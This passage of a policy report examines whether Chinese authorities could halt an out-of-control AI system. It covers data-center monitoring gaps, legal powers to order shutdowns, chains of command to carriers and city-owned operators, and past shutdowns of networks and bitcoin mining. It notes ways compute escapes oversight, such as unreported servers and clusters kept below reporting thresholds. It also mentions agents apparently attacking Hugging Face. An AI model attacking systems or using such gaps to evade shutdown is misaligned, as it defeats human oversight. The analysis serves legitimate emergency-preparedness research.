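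The 70% figure and the nationwide claim can both be true if every province is connected but some centers are not. The missing 30% would matter a great deal in an emergency, since it is about 650 EFLOPS, more than twice what the three carriers together reported in mid-2026.

### Why the figures may be incomplete

Until recently, companies reported much of the data themselves by filling in forms. A company hoping for a subsidy may overstate its capacity, and one with chips it wants to hide, such as smuggled ones, may leave them out. Automatic monitoring should reduce mistakes and delays, but the software needs access to the machines. An operator could leave a server off the system, and officials might notice only if they compared the figures with the building's electricity use.

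Small centers can also escape oversight. Shanghai's threshold is 100 racks at 2.5 kilowatts each, or 250 kilowatts in total. A server with eight top-end AI chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so a center with 200 such chips, enough to run many copies of a leading model, could stay just under the limit.

How often the data arrives also matters, and MIIT has not made this public. Monthly figures are enough for planning power lines. Officials would need data at least every few minutes to see that a cluster has suddenly become busy, or to confirm that it has stopped after an order.

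### Why scheduling is harder than monitoring

China's computing centers use more than ten kinds of AI chips, and each kind has different software for programming the chips and passing data between them, Xia Lixue told China Securities Journal in June 2026. Xia heads Infinigence AI, which sells software for combining different chips. A platform therefore can't treat 64 free chips in one city as a replacement for 64 in another. It also needs an adapter for each center's software, and a stop command would have to pass through the same adapters.

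Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told the newspaper that scheduling across clusters with different chips was especially difficult. He also said that if the chips are in the north and the data is in the south, moving the data wastes time and capacity. Some stages of a job depend mainly on chips, while others depend mainly on fast storage.

Network delays have become less of a problem. By March 2026, data could travel between any two hubs, or from any province to the hubs, in 20 milliseconds or less. That is fast enough to send a job to another region or to send a command to stop it. Splitting one training job between distant sites is far more demanding, and in January CAICT said this was still limited to short-distance trials. CAICT's assessment is more cautious than Liu Yunjie's claim of 98% efficiency across 2,000 kilometers, and it suggests that most large training jobs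 still run at a single site, which makes them easier to stop.

Long-distance lines are also getting cheaper. Fang Lei, the chairman of the computing company DataCanvas, said that renting a 100-gigabit line between Jinan and Beijing now costs 200,000 to 300,000 yuan a year, down from perhaps more than a million two years earlier. This is a tiny fraction of the price per gigabit that Hanso reported. They may have been describing different services, but many more customers could afford to use machines in two cities at Fang's price.

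Cao told Huanqiu that each center has its own operator, owner and way of making money, and that these differences might be harder to overcome than incompatible chips. A center with plenty of customers has little to gain from letting a platform send it more, and may not want competitors to see how busy it is.

### Letting customers choose

Some in the industry think that only the customer should decide where a job runs. Fang expects AI companies to buy computing from several suppliers and build their own systems for dividing work among them, because they care most about the cost. He wants customers to do this rather than suppliers. He didn't object to government platforms, and said that the state's networks provide the foundation for such a market. He sells computing by the unit, so he also stands to gain when customers shop around.

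The NDRC has expressed a similar view. At a press conference in June 2026, it said market forces would play the decisive role in building the computing network, according to China Securities Journal. But it also called for better monitoring and "market-based scheduling". Tang was more sympathetic to central coordination, at least while chips are scarce, but his priority was for Tencent to make better use of the machines it already has.

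The market approach makes it harder to stop a job. Suppose an AI company splits its work between a DataCanvas cluster in Anhui and a carrier's cluster in Ningxia. Each supplier sees only its own part, and the complete list of machines is in the customer's software. Officials could quickly get the list from a cooperative customer, but if the customer had lost control of its system, officials would have to assemble the list from the suppliers' records. A national platform that placed every job would already have the list, but neither the NDRC nor the companies seem to want such a platform.

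### The November 2026 plan

In November 2026, MIIT, the Cyberspace Administration and the NDRC issued a plan for communications networks through 2030. It calls for a unified national platform to monitor and schedule computing, according to Global Times. The three bodies also want more clusters of over 10,000 AI cards, faster links between the hubs and the places with the most customers, and computing at three levels: hubs, regions and small sites close to users.

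A unified platform could solve the problem of several agencies keeping separate lists. But it is unclear whether it would replace the trial platform and MIIT's systems, connect them, or operate alongside them. It is also unclear which of the three bodies would run it and how much control it would have over the machines.

The Global Times summary of the plan mentions no power to suspend computing in an emergency. This is only weak evidence that the plan lacks one, because a newspaper summary could easily leave out such a detail, especially when the plan also covers 6G, satellites and submarine cables.

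The 2025 action plan is clearer. In it, MIIT tells those involved to write emergency plans and hold drills, but the aim, as in its 2023 plan, is to keep the machines running. The drills could still help with a shutdown, since staff would at least learn whom to call at another center and how long an answer takes.

MIIT also asks for common rules on how centers connect to the platforms, accept jobs and leave. Rules on leaving could one day let a platform expel a center that ignored its instructions. The center would lose the customers the platform sent it, but its machines would stay on and any job already running there would continue.

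## Who has the authority to order a shutdown, and must the operators obey?

Chinese officials can legally order an AI data center to stop, and its operator must obey whether or not the state owns it. Their clearest power comes from a general law on disasters and other emergencies, not from any rule about computing. Managers at the state carriers have a further reason to comply because the party controls their careers. It is less clear who would give the order when the machines are in one province and the harm is in another, or how it would reach a hired operator.

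### Cutting off a region's network

Article 60 of the Cybersecurity Law allows temporary measures "such as restrictions on network communications" in specified regions, to protect national security and public order or to deal with a major public-security incident (*Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, translated by Georgetown University's CSET, 2026). The State Council, China's central government, must decide on the measures or approve them. This is the text as amended by the national legislature in October 2025, which took effect on January 1, 2026 (NPC Observer, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*).

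If the State Council cut communications in Ulanqab, an AI agent running there could no longer reach outside systems, but a training job could continue because the computers would still be running. Other users in the city would lose service too. The words "such as" in Article 60 leave room for other measures, and a government in a hurry might read them to include switching off servers, but the article doesn't mention computing.

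Articles 57 and 58 come closer to giving officials this power. After a cybersecurity incident, the authorities must require network operators to take the technical measures needed to remove the danger and keep the harm from spreading. Ending a computing job could easily count as such a measure. Departments at the provincial level or above can also summon the head of a company that runs a network and demand changes. The law defines networks broadly, as systems of computers that store and process information as well as transmit it, and "operators" include a network's owner, manager and service provider. In the Guizhou example, officials could therefore send the same demand to the city's company and to China Telecom, although only China Telecom could carry it out quickly.

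The police can also use Article 30, which requires network operators to give "technical support and assistance" to police and state security agencies that are investigating crimes or protecting national security. An officer investigating an AI-run break-in could ask a carrier to identify the customer behind it. The article doesn't specify whether assistance includes stopping the customer's computing job.

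The fines are small for companies of this size. An operator that neglects its basic security duties or its emergency plan usually faces a fine of at most 500,000 yuan, or up to 10 million yuan if the consequences are exceptionally severe. Even the largest fine would be about 0.2% of what China Mobile earned from intelligent computing in the first half of 2026. The managers responsible might worry more about personal fines, which can reach 1 million yuan.

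The 2025 amendments added an article on AI that commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure and to strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision. The article does not give any agency the power to halt an AI system.

### Banning the use of equipment

The Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, is a better basis for a shutdown order. It covers natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and "social safety" incidents. After an accident, Article 73 lets the government in charge ban or restrict the use of equipment and facilities, close premises, and halt business activity that could make the harm worse. This wording is broad enough to cover a cluster of AI chips, though the law doesn't mention computing.

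An out-of-control AI system would probably count as an accident. In February 2025, the party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a national emergency plan that puts cybersecurity, data-security and information-security incidents in the accident category, and crime and terrorism under social safety. If officials decided that someone was using the AI system for an attack, they could invoke Article 74 to take control of buildings, equipment and the electricity supply in a given area. They could stop the machines under either category, but they would have to decide which one applied.

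Article 17 of the law makes the county government responsible for acting first and reporting upward. A higher government takes over if the county can't control the harm, and the State Council, under the premier, handles the gravest cases. A mayor could therefore order a local data center to stop a job without Beijing's approval and before anyone there knew about it.

Ordering a shutdown is more complicated when the data center and the emergency are in different regions. Article 78 requires organizations at the place where an emergency happens to obey the government's orders. Suppose an AI agent running in Ulanqab is disabling hospital computers in Shanghai. Shanghai's government can give orders to the hospitals but has no authority over the data center. Inner Mongolia's government has that authority but may see no emergency in its own region. Under Article 18, when an emergency crosses regional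 boundaries, responsibility passes to the government above all the affected regions, or jointly to the governments above each of them. Only the State Council is above both Shanghai and Inner Mongolia. The same would be true for the Chongqing company training a model in Xinjiang.

Other provisions let officials demand information they need for an emergency response, which could include leases, customer lists and the names of contractors. Officials can also requisition equipment and facilities, but they must return them afterward and pay compensation. Taking over a data center would not by itself give them the administrator passwords.

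The law also requires officials to choose the measure that does the least damage to other people's rights, which favors ending one job over cutting power to a whole campus. If nobody knew which job to end, officials might lose time working out whether a power cut was justified. Once the danger is under control, they must lift the emergency measures, though they can take or continue other steps to keep the incident from recurring. Keeping a model off for months would probably require a separate legal basis, such as a court order or a regulator's ban.

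A preventive shutdown is harder to justify. The law defines an emergency as something that happens suddenly and causes, or may cause, serious harm to society. A model that has broken out of its test environment could meet that definition before it hurts anyone, but a model that only gives worrying answers in a laboratory probably would not.

Disobeying a lawful order can bring administrative penalties if the consequences are serious. Public officials directly responsible for the refusal also face disciplinary action. Chinese law counts managers of state companies as public officials, so a manager at China Mobile could be disciplined this way, but one at ByteDance could not.

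### Rules for keeping services running

The powers written specifically for telecom networks are mainly meant to keep them working. Article 63 of the Telecommunications Regulations, last revised in 2016, allows MIIT to commandeer telecom facilities in an emergency, such as a major natural disaster, to keep important communications open. MIIT needs the State Council's approval to do this.

Other articles discourage interruptions. A telecom company must apply 90 days before it stops doing business, and it may not suspend a customer's service without a good reason. An emergency order would presumably be a good reason, but a cautious manager might want the order in writing. The regulator can revoke a company's license for serious security offenses, but revocation punishes past conduct and is too slow for an emergency.

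The *Critical Information Infrastructure Security Protection Regulations* (2021, translated by DigiChina) have a similar aim. They cover systems whose failure could gravely harm the country. Regulators in each industry decide which systems are critical and notify their operators. The Ministry of Public Security guides and supervises protection work, and the CAC coordinates it. Operators must check the backgrounds of key staff, hold emergency drills and report serious incidents. Regulators can inspect operators and demand repairs, but the regulations give them no specific power to order a system to stop. A complete loss of function is one of the "especially grave" incidents that regulators must report upward. If MIIT has designated a carrier's AI center as critical, a shutdown would look in the reporting system like the kind of failure these rules are meant to prevent.

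| Legal basis | Who can give the order | Central approval | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 60 | Not specified | State Council | Communications in specified regions |
| Cybersecurity Law, Articles 57–58 | For demands after a summons, departments at the provincial level or above | Not specified | Necessary measures by network operators, possibly including ending a job |
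| Emergency Response Law, Articles 73–74 | The government in charge of the response | Not required for every order | Equipment, premises and business activity, or the power supply in a social safety incident |
| Telecommunications Regulations, Article 63 | MIIT | State Council | Telecom facilities needed to keep communications open |
| Critical infrastructure regulations | Industry regulators and police | Not specified | Inspections, repairs, drills and reporting, with no specific power to stop a system |

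### AI in the national emergency plan

The 2025 emergency plan mentions AI security once, in a list of things officials should monitor, alongside food safety, earthquakes and unusual movements in financial markets. It contains no procedure for stopping an AI system. It leaves detailed measures to specialized plans for each kind of emergency, and puts the office of the central cyberspace commission in charge of coordinating the response to cybersecurity incidents.

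Some of the plan's general instructions would still help. Officials are to raise the response level decisively for unlikely but high-risk extreme events. An organization involved in an emergency must act at once to control it and report truthfully, without waiting for an order. The plan binds party committees and governments, whose leaders can face punishment if they break the rules or fail to hold the required drills. Companies must follow it mainly because of the laws that back it.

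The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is closer to the subject but has less force. The CAC guided its preparation, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The framework, released in September 2025, adds a principle on preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, said its aims extend to the long-term survival of humanity, according to China Daily (2025).

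*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the framework as a roadmap for standards that shows how technical experts and policy advisers in China see the risks. A roadmap does not bind operators, but its recommendations could become binding if officials turned them into mandatory national standards, which the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to follow. Even then, a standard requiring developers to build a stop function would not establish who could order them to use it.

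In October 2026 the party and the State Council issued opinions on new quality productive forces that called for an emergency response system for AI. A specialized plan would fill much of this gap if it named a commander, defined levels of AI incidents and listed the operators to call.

### The incident channel with the United States

In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House and Chinese State Council statements use nearly the same words, except that the American one refers to "SI", for superintelligence, where the Chinese one refers to AI. The passages that ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from both statements don't mention halting compute. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments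 were also due to hold another round of talks by November.

Before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American proposal as a notification system for incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. A warning from Washington could give Beijing a reason to stop a job, but the channel doesn't oblige it to.

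The channel might improve incident reporting inside China. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one country notifies the other. The domestic reporting rules would help Chinese officials even if they never used the channel, because officials need to know about an incident before they can order a shutdown in response.

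### Shareholder and party

Officials can also put pressure on the carriers through ownership and party appointments. As their shareholder, SASAC can evaluate managers and approve major changes to the business, but China's 2008 law on state-owned assets forbids it to interfere in a company's operations beyond its role as an investor. The Telecommunications Regulations also call for the separation of government and business. So neither SASAC nor MIIT has a general right to run the carriers' machines.

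The party has more direct influence because executives whose jobs depend on it have good reason to do what its leaders ask. Its Organization Department chooses the top executives of about 50 large central companies, including the three carriers, and these executives typically rank as vice ministers. In November 2004, although the carriers were competitors with shareholders in Hong Kong and New York, the party moved the head of China Unicom to China Mobile, a senior China Mobile executive to the top job at China Telecom, and a senior China Telecom executive to the top job at China Unicom.

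The party also has a formal role inside the companies, because rules it issued in 2020 require a state company's party committee to discuss major business decisions before the board or the managers make them. The head of the party group is usually also the chairman. Yang Jie held both positions at China Telecom in 2018, according to the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao, and moved to lead China Mobile the next year. If the party's leaders wanted a carrier to stop a computing job, they could call one person who held both positions.

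The carriers accept political tasks that bring them little profit. Since 2002, China Telecom has been responsible for helping several poor counties, including some in Tibet and Xinjiang, with money and seconded staff. By 2018 its poverty work covered 684 counties, according to Wenhui Bao. The article ran in a special section on the telecom industry and is full of praise, so its figures may be too high. Poverty relief takes years, so this work doesn't show how quickly the company could obey an emergency shutdown order.

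### From Beijing to a provincial branch

If the State Council wanted to stop a job at China Mobile's center in Hohhot, it could contact the head of the company's party group, who would tell headquarters to act. Headquarters would then instruct its cloud subsidiary or the Inner Mongolia branch to end the job. This is probably the fastest way, especially if the new Office of Computing Power can already reach the site's control plane from Beijing.

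The order could also go through the regulator, MIIT, which directs a telecom administration in each province. These administrations supervise the carriers' local branches. MIIT can also write to headquarters directly, as it did in a 2009 notice on reporting internet security incidents, which was addressed to both the provincial administrations and all three carrier groups. That notice concerned information sharing, and a carrier might want a firmer legal basis before interrupting service to paying customers.

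The local government also has a claim to command. Under the 2025 emergency plan, the provincial party committee and government normally lead the response to a major emergency on the ground. In Panjin, a city in the northeastern province of Liaoning, the communications emergency plan puts a vice mayor in command and requires the local branches of all three carriers to write their own plans and file them with the city's communications office. But Panjin's plan is for restoring communications, so branch staff who practice it learn to take orders from the vice mayor while keeping the network running.

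A branch manager could thus get different requests from headquarters, the provincial telecom administration and the local government within the same hour. Headquarters might want one job stopped, for instance, while the city wants the whole building switched off. The planners seem to have foreseen such friction, because in a national response the central command's duties include coordinating relations between local governments and the central organizations in their area, which could include a carrier's branch.

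### From Beijing to a city-owned company

An order to a city-owned company would pass through more organizations. To stop a job at Wenzhou's AI computing center, for example, the State Council would normally tell the Zhejiang provincial government, which would tell the city, which would tell Wenzhou Data Group and, through it, any contractor that runs the servers. SASAC in Beijing would have no direct role, because the city's asset office or another city body holds the shares.

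The city's party committee can discipline or replace the city company's managers, but not a private contractor's engineers. The engineers would have to obey a lawful government order, but a phone call from the company might not count as one. If the city knew who the contractor was, it could avoid a dispute by addressing its order to the contractor as well as the company.

If the city noticed the problem first, it could act faster than Beijing. The city can use its own powers under the Emergency Response Law, and the mayor may know the company's chairman. But the city may have borrowed money to build the center, which would give its officials a financial reason to hope the problem was minor.

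### From ownership to obedience

The usual case for believing that China could shut down its state-owned computing is simple:

1. The state owns the company.
2. An owner appoints the managers.
3. Managers obey whoever appoints them.
4. The state can therefore stop the company's machines.

The claim about ownership is largely true of the carriers. The Telecommunications Regulations require a company that provides basic telecom services to be at least 51% state-owned. But a city-owned company belongs to the city, not the central government, and a carrier may run servers that belong to a private leasing company. In the case of leased servers, owning the carrier would still help the state shut them down if the carrier controlled them.

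Appointments give the party effective control at the top of a carrier, where it picks the chairman. The company picks most of the people who run its data centers, and their careers depend on their superiors there. The central leadership has probably never heard of them, and it is even further removed from a contractor's engineer on the night shift.

The law professors Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argue in *Beyond Ownership* (2015) that ownership is a poor guide to how much influence the Chinese state has over a company. Large state companies have their own interests and political connections, and their formal shareholder, which for central companies is SASAC, can struggle to control them. In 2010, for example, SASAC told 78 central companies whose main business was not property to leave the real estate market, and some still held property years later. Large private companies depend on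 the state for licenses, credit and protection, and many of their founders belong to political bodies.

If Milhaupt and Zheng are right, state ownership matters less for a shutdown, but a shutdown is no less likely. If private companies also depend on the state, Huawei or Alibaba might obey as quickly as China Mobile, or even more quickly, since a private founder has no vice-ministerial rank to protect him or her. Milhaupt and Zheng were also writing about corporate governance, where a company can delay for years, and the party has since strengthened its position inside state companies. Their warning about weak shareholders therefore applies better to SASAC than to the party's Organization Department.

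Research on China's bureaucracy suggests that even managers who are willing to obey may not know whom to follow. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), the political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied large energy projects and found that authority below the top leaders was divided among ministries and provinces. A ministry and a province have the same rank, so neither can give the other a binding order, and they have to bargain or appeal to someone above them. Lieberthal named this model "fragmented authoritarianism" in a 1992 book he co-edited with David Lampton.

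AI computing is open to this kind of bargaining because the NDRC, MIIT, the CAC, the police and local governments all have some authority over it. If MIIT wanted a province to close a city's data center and the province refused, MIIT would have to go to the State Council. Negotiations over dams and power plants take years, but officials might agree within an hour that a dangerous system had to stop.

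The main reply to the fragmentation argument is that China's leaders can override these divisions when they care enough. In a campaign, they choose one goal, put a senior official in charge, suspend ordinary priorities and judge local leaders by the result. The sociologist Xueguang Zhou describes campaigns as a way of interrupting bureaucratic routine when it has failed. Under the emergency system, the central leadership can similarly set up a national command with members from the party, the government, the military and the provinces, and officials who disobey their superiors can face punishment.

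This reply is strong if the emergency lasts for days. Once the Politburo had made a shutdown its main priority, few governors or carrier executives would risk their careers to protect a customer's training job. But a campaign can start only after leaders have recognized the problem and agreed on what they want, so in the first hours the decision would fall to whoever was nearest. Recognizing the problem can itself take days. OpenAI needed about a week to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

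The penalties may not push that person to act quickly. Under Article 95 of the Emergency Response Law, officials can face discipline for handling an emergency badly as well as for responding late. A branch manager who waits for written confirmation can blame the delay on procedure, which is easier to defend than cutting off a hospital by mistake. But once a campaign is under way, local leaders who will be judged on whether the AI system has stopped have little reason to spare other customers, and may order a blackout when ending a single job would have been enough.

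## What happened when the state ordered networks or computing to stop before?

The Chinese state has cut a whole region off from the internet within about a day and kept it offline for months, using the same carriers that now sell AI computing. It has had more trouble stopping computers. Bitcoin mining seemed to vanish from China within weeks of a 2021 crackdown but reappeared in the statistics by September. A 2025 order to keep foreign AI chips out of state-funded data centers reportedly halted some projects, but officials in Jilin province were promoting a new center with Nvidia chips the following April.

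### The Xinjiang cutoff, 2009–2010

On July 5, 2009, riots broke out between Han Chinese and Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. Nearly 200 people died. Officials claimed that agitators had used the internet to stir up the violence, and cut off internet access, text messages and international calls, according to *China says Internet fully restored in Xinjiang* (McDonald, 2010).

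The carriers cut service themselves. According to an internet user's account in Global Voices' *China* (2010), service stopped from midnight on July 6, first on China Telecom's network, Chinanet, and then at China Mobile and China Unicom. "Midnight" could mean the start or the end of that day, so the carriers took between a few hours and a little over a day to cut service. This is one person's recollection, published more than a year later, but carrier staff confirmed the carriers' part in the restrictions. In January 2010, a China Mobile operator told the Associated Press (2010) that phones from outside Xinjiang still couldn't roam there, and a China Telecom operator said that anyone who wanted to call abroad had to show identification at a branch office.

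It is less clear who gave the order. *Trapped in A Virtual Cage*, by the advocacy group Uyghur Human Rights Project, attributes it only to "Chinese state officials". Shine's *Internet restored in full in Xinjiang* reports that the regional government announced the end of the cutoff, so that government was probably in charge by then, but the original decision could have come from Beijing.

During the shutdown, users could still reach websites hosted in Xinjiang and a few government sites elsewhere. The authorities later opened a regional network with local news, bank and government websites, according to Fox Business' *China starts restoring Internet in divided Muslim region*. They seem to have worked out which services the region needed only after cutting access.

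Service returned gradually, and the controls became more precise. In late December the regional government let people visit approved sites such as those of Xinhua and the *People's Daily*. Text messaging returned in January with a limit of 20 messages a day, according to Jamaica Observer's *What Internet?* (2010), and people sent 42.84 million messages on the first day. At 20 messages per phone, the carriers must have been enforcing the limit on at least 2.1 million phones. They could do this because every message passed through their equipment and came from a known account. Full service returned on May 14, 2010, ten months after the riots.

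Officials hardly needed inspectors to check that the carriers had obeyed, because anyone in Urumqi who could load a foreign website would have shown that the cutoff had failed. To get online, dozens of people took a 13-hour train ride every weekend to an internet café in Liuyuan, a small town in neighboring Gansu, according to OpenNet Initiative's *What Internet?* (2010). Companies that traded with Central Asia went back to faxes or sent staff to other provinces to read email, and scientists lost contact with research partners, according to Tech Wire Asia's *China says Internet fully restored in Xinjiang*.

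*Internet available in Xinjiang but controls over information remain*, by the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body that monitors human rights, criticizes the restrictions for covering all internet traffic and text messages for months, even though it was unclear what part internet use and texting had played in the violence. The same objection would apply if officials cut off a city because of one computing job.

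The Xinjiang cutoff is good evidence that the carriers obey and can keep a network closed for as long as their superiors want. It provides little evidence about whether the state could stop computers, because the machines there stayed on and could still communicate with one another. An AI system running in Xinjiang might have been able to reach the local banks and government offices whose websites were still available.

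### The crackdown on bitcoin mining, 2021

The ban on cryptocurrency mining is the closest China has come to a national order to stop computing. Bitcoin miners run specialized machines that make trillions of guesses a second at a numerical puzzle, and a correct guess earns new coins. The network's hashrate is the number of guesses all the machines make each second.

In May 2021 a State Council committee on financial stability called for a crackdown on bitcoin mining and trading, and provinces then issued their own orders. On June 18, Sichuan, where miners used cheap hydropower, told power companies to cut off 26 suspected mining projects within two days. Officials could do this without passwords or the miners' cooperation, and they could do it safely because mining machines do nothing useful for anyone else.

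The best-known estimates of China's share of bitcoin mining come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research center at Cambridge University. *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that the share was already falling sharply before the crackdown. In June 2021 China still had 34.3% of the world's hashrate, according to CoinDesk's *China Can’t Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022). The Cambridge series then shows 0.0% for July and August and 22.3% for September. In January 2022 China had 21.1%, second only to the United States, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

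The zero is almost certainly wrong. The Cambridge researchers infer where miners are from the location data of mining pools, which combine the work of many miners and divide the rewards. These data are based on the internet addresses from which miners connect, so a miner in Sichuan who connects through a server in another country appears to be in that country. Miners seem to have used such servers to hide their locations until they felt safe, according to South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*.

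The size of the September rebound supports this explanation. China's hashrate rose from zero to 30.47 exahashes (billion billion guesses) a second, according to Forkast. A good machine at the time made about 100 trillion guesses a second and drew about 3 kilowatts, so this was the output of roughly 300,000 machines drawing 0.9 gigawatts. All of Ulanqab's data centers together used about that much power on average in the first half of 2026. Miners probably didn't install so many machines in a month during a crackdown. Most of the machines had probably kept running, or had stayed in place with the power off.

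The government also acted as if mining had continued after July 2021. That September, the NDRC and other central bodies banned new mining projects and told provinces to phase out existing ones.

The true share after September is also uncertain. It could be higher than the Cambridge figure if some miners were still hiding their location. It could also be lower, because the researchers have data only from the pools that work with them, and those pools may have had unusually many Chinese customers.

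Some mining did leave China or stop. Between the end of April and the end of August, the US share of the hashrate rose from 16.8% to 35.4%, Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1% and Russia's from 6.8% to 11%, according to Rauchs. But these figures exaggerate the move abroad. When China's share drops to zero in the data, every other country's share rises even if miners there have added no machines, and a Chinese miner who connects through a server in Kazakhstan is counted in Kazakhstan's share.

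Some miners operated inside state-owned units. In November 2021, about five months after the main closures, the NDRC named mining in these units as a main target of its campaign. It also threatened to raise electricity prices for institutions that mined with power bought at the cheap household rate. That month, the party expelled Xiao Yi, a former party secretary of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, after its discipline inspectors found that he had abused his power to attract and support mining companies, among other offenses. A court later sentenced him to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power. A local leader with a stake in the machines can thus protect them, although the party may eventually punish him for it.

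Once officials found a mine, they could stop it within days. But they had no complete list of mines and no reliable way to tell whether the others had stopped. Data from mining pools was unreliable because it depended on what miners chose to reveal. Meter readings at each site would have been harder to fake, but inspectors would have needed to find the sites first.

### Foreign chips in state-funded data centers, 2025–2026

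In the third order, regulators told new data-center projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, Reuters reported in November 2025, citing two unnamed sources. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them, according to the Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *China Bans Foreign AI Chips From State-Funded Data Centres, Sources Say*. Officials would decide case by case on projects further along. The order covered Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, and the more powerful H200 and B200.

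The government has not confirmed the order. James reported in *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, report claims* that the government had not published a directive at the time. Reuters' sources didn't name the body that issued the order or know whether it applied to the whole country. The Cyberspace Administration and the NDRC did not respond to questions.

The phrase "any state funds" would cover many projects. Reuters found more than $100 billion in state funding for AI data centers since 2021, and most Chinese data centers have received some. But the order only restricted which chips a project could use, so a developer could comply and still open a data center later with different hardware. The order doesn't seem to have applied to centers that were already running. In Wuxi, for example, the city government had announced in March 2025 that a cluster of Nvidia H800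 chips was in operation.

The order seems to have had some effect within weeks. One of Reuters' unnamed sources said the order had already halted some projects before construction began. The source gave the example of a center with Nvidia chips that a private technology company was planning in a northwestern province, partly with state money. A planned data center is much easier to halt than a working one, though, because it has no users yet.

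A year later Reuters looked again at Chinese demand for Nvidia's chips, reviewing more than 150 tenders, contracts, investment plans and company disclosures. It found over 23 billion yuan (more than $3 billion) of projects and equipment deals involving restricted Nvidia chips, according to AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. Local governments backed some of them. "Restricted" refers to American export controls rather than the Chinese order, and the reporters did not set out to test the effect of that order.

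Mint's *Nvidia processors power Chinese AI data centre projects worth $3 billion* describes several of the projects.

| Place | Reported value | Chips in the plan | State involvement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xianyou, Fujian | 6.2 billion yuan | H100 | Not stated | Seeking partners |
| Shaanxi | 3 billion yuan | H100 and H200 | A subsidiary of the state-owned engineering group Sinomach has a contract | Contract signed |
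| Jilin | 2.26 billion yuan | H100 and Chinese chips | A government prospectus promotes it | Planned, with about 80% from bank loans |
| Inner Mongolia | 1.5 billion yuan | 625 H200 servers | Not stated | Two buildings reportedly under construction in June 2026 |
| Gansu | 1.16 billion yuan | About 3,072 H100 and H200 | A state-owned builder's subsidiary leads the contractors | Contract awarded in July 2026; delivery of the chips unclear |

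These projects don't prove that anyone broke the order. A state-owned builder can work on a privately funded project, and a bank loan may not count as state funding. The largest project was still looking for partners, and the project values all include buildings and power systems as well as chips. Jilin comes closest to a conflict, because its officials published a prospectus that included H100 chips about half a year after the order. They may not have received the order, may have thought it didn't apply to them, or may have expected nobody to enforce it. Because the order isn't public, a developer can't easily tell which explanation is right.

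Chinese universities and research institutions also kept buying restricted Nvidia chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found that they bought at least 56 between July 2025 and January 2026, for about $1.7 million. Few of these purchases are likely to count as new data centers, but they suggest that public institutions still wanted foreign chips.

The market as a whole has moved toward Chinese chips. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, according to IDC figures in Baptista and Pan's *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. That gave it 34% of shipments, against 28% for Huawei. IDC says government agencies and telecom companies are among those adopting the kinds of AI chips that Chinese firms dominate. We would expect this shift if state buyers were obeying the order, but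 American export controls also pushed sales toward Chinese chips, and IDC doesn't separate state-funded data centers from the rest.

There is also some evidence of Nvidia's best chips on a carrier's network. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava reported finding 32 B300 chips through monitoring software that their operators had left open to the internet, and Liu's *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* linked them to China Telecom. The carrier may not own the chips, because customers who buy its internet connections also use its addresses. Lava also cautioned that traffic can pass through China while the hardware is elsewhere, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*. Lava found 4,724 Nvidia chips on addresses that appeared to be in China. If an outside firm can find chips through open monitoring pages,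 officials could use the same kind of data to check compliance at sites that agreed to provide it. At other sites, they would face the same problem they had with the miners.

Beijing's later instructions made the rules less clear. In January 2026, it reportedly asked some technology companies to stop ordering H200 chips, according to Reuters' *China Tells Tech Firms to Halt Nvidia H200 Orders* (2026). In June, the draft of the $295 billion data-center plan called for 80% Chinese technology, according to Constantin's *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (2026). If that share included AI chips, the plan would leave room for foreign ones that the 2025 order had ruled out.

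Bans on foreign technology can still work, but far too slowly for an emergency. In 2023 Beijing barred the products of Micron, the largest American memory-chip maker, from China's critical infrastructure, and by late 2025 Micron had decided to stop selling server chips in the country.

### Speed, completeness and persistence

| | Xinjiang cutoff | Mining crackdown | Foreign-chip order |
|---|---|---|---|
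| Who gave the order | Government officials, level unclear | A State Council committee, then provinces and ministries | Unnamed regulators |
| Who carried it out | The three carriers | Local governments, power companies and mine owners | Developers of data centers |
| Speed | About a day or less | Days at known sites | Some projects reportedly on hold within weeks |
| Completeness | Very high for outside connections | Partial, and unknown at the time | Unclear |
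| What stayed on | Computers and a regional network | Probably a large part of the mining | Existing centers and some advanced projects |
| How officials could check | By trying to connect | Inspections and electricity use | Inspections of sites and purchases |
| Persistence | Ten months, with gradual relaxation | Mining visible again by September 2021 | New plans with Nvidia chips in 2026 |

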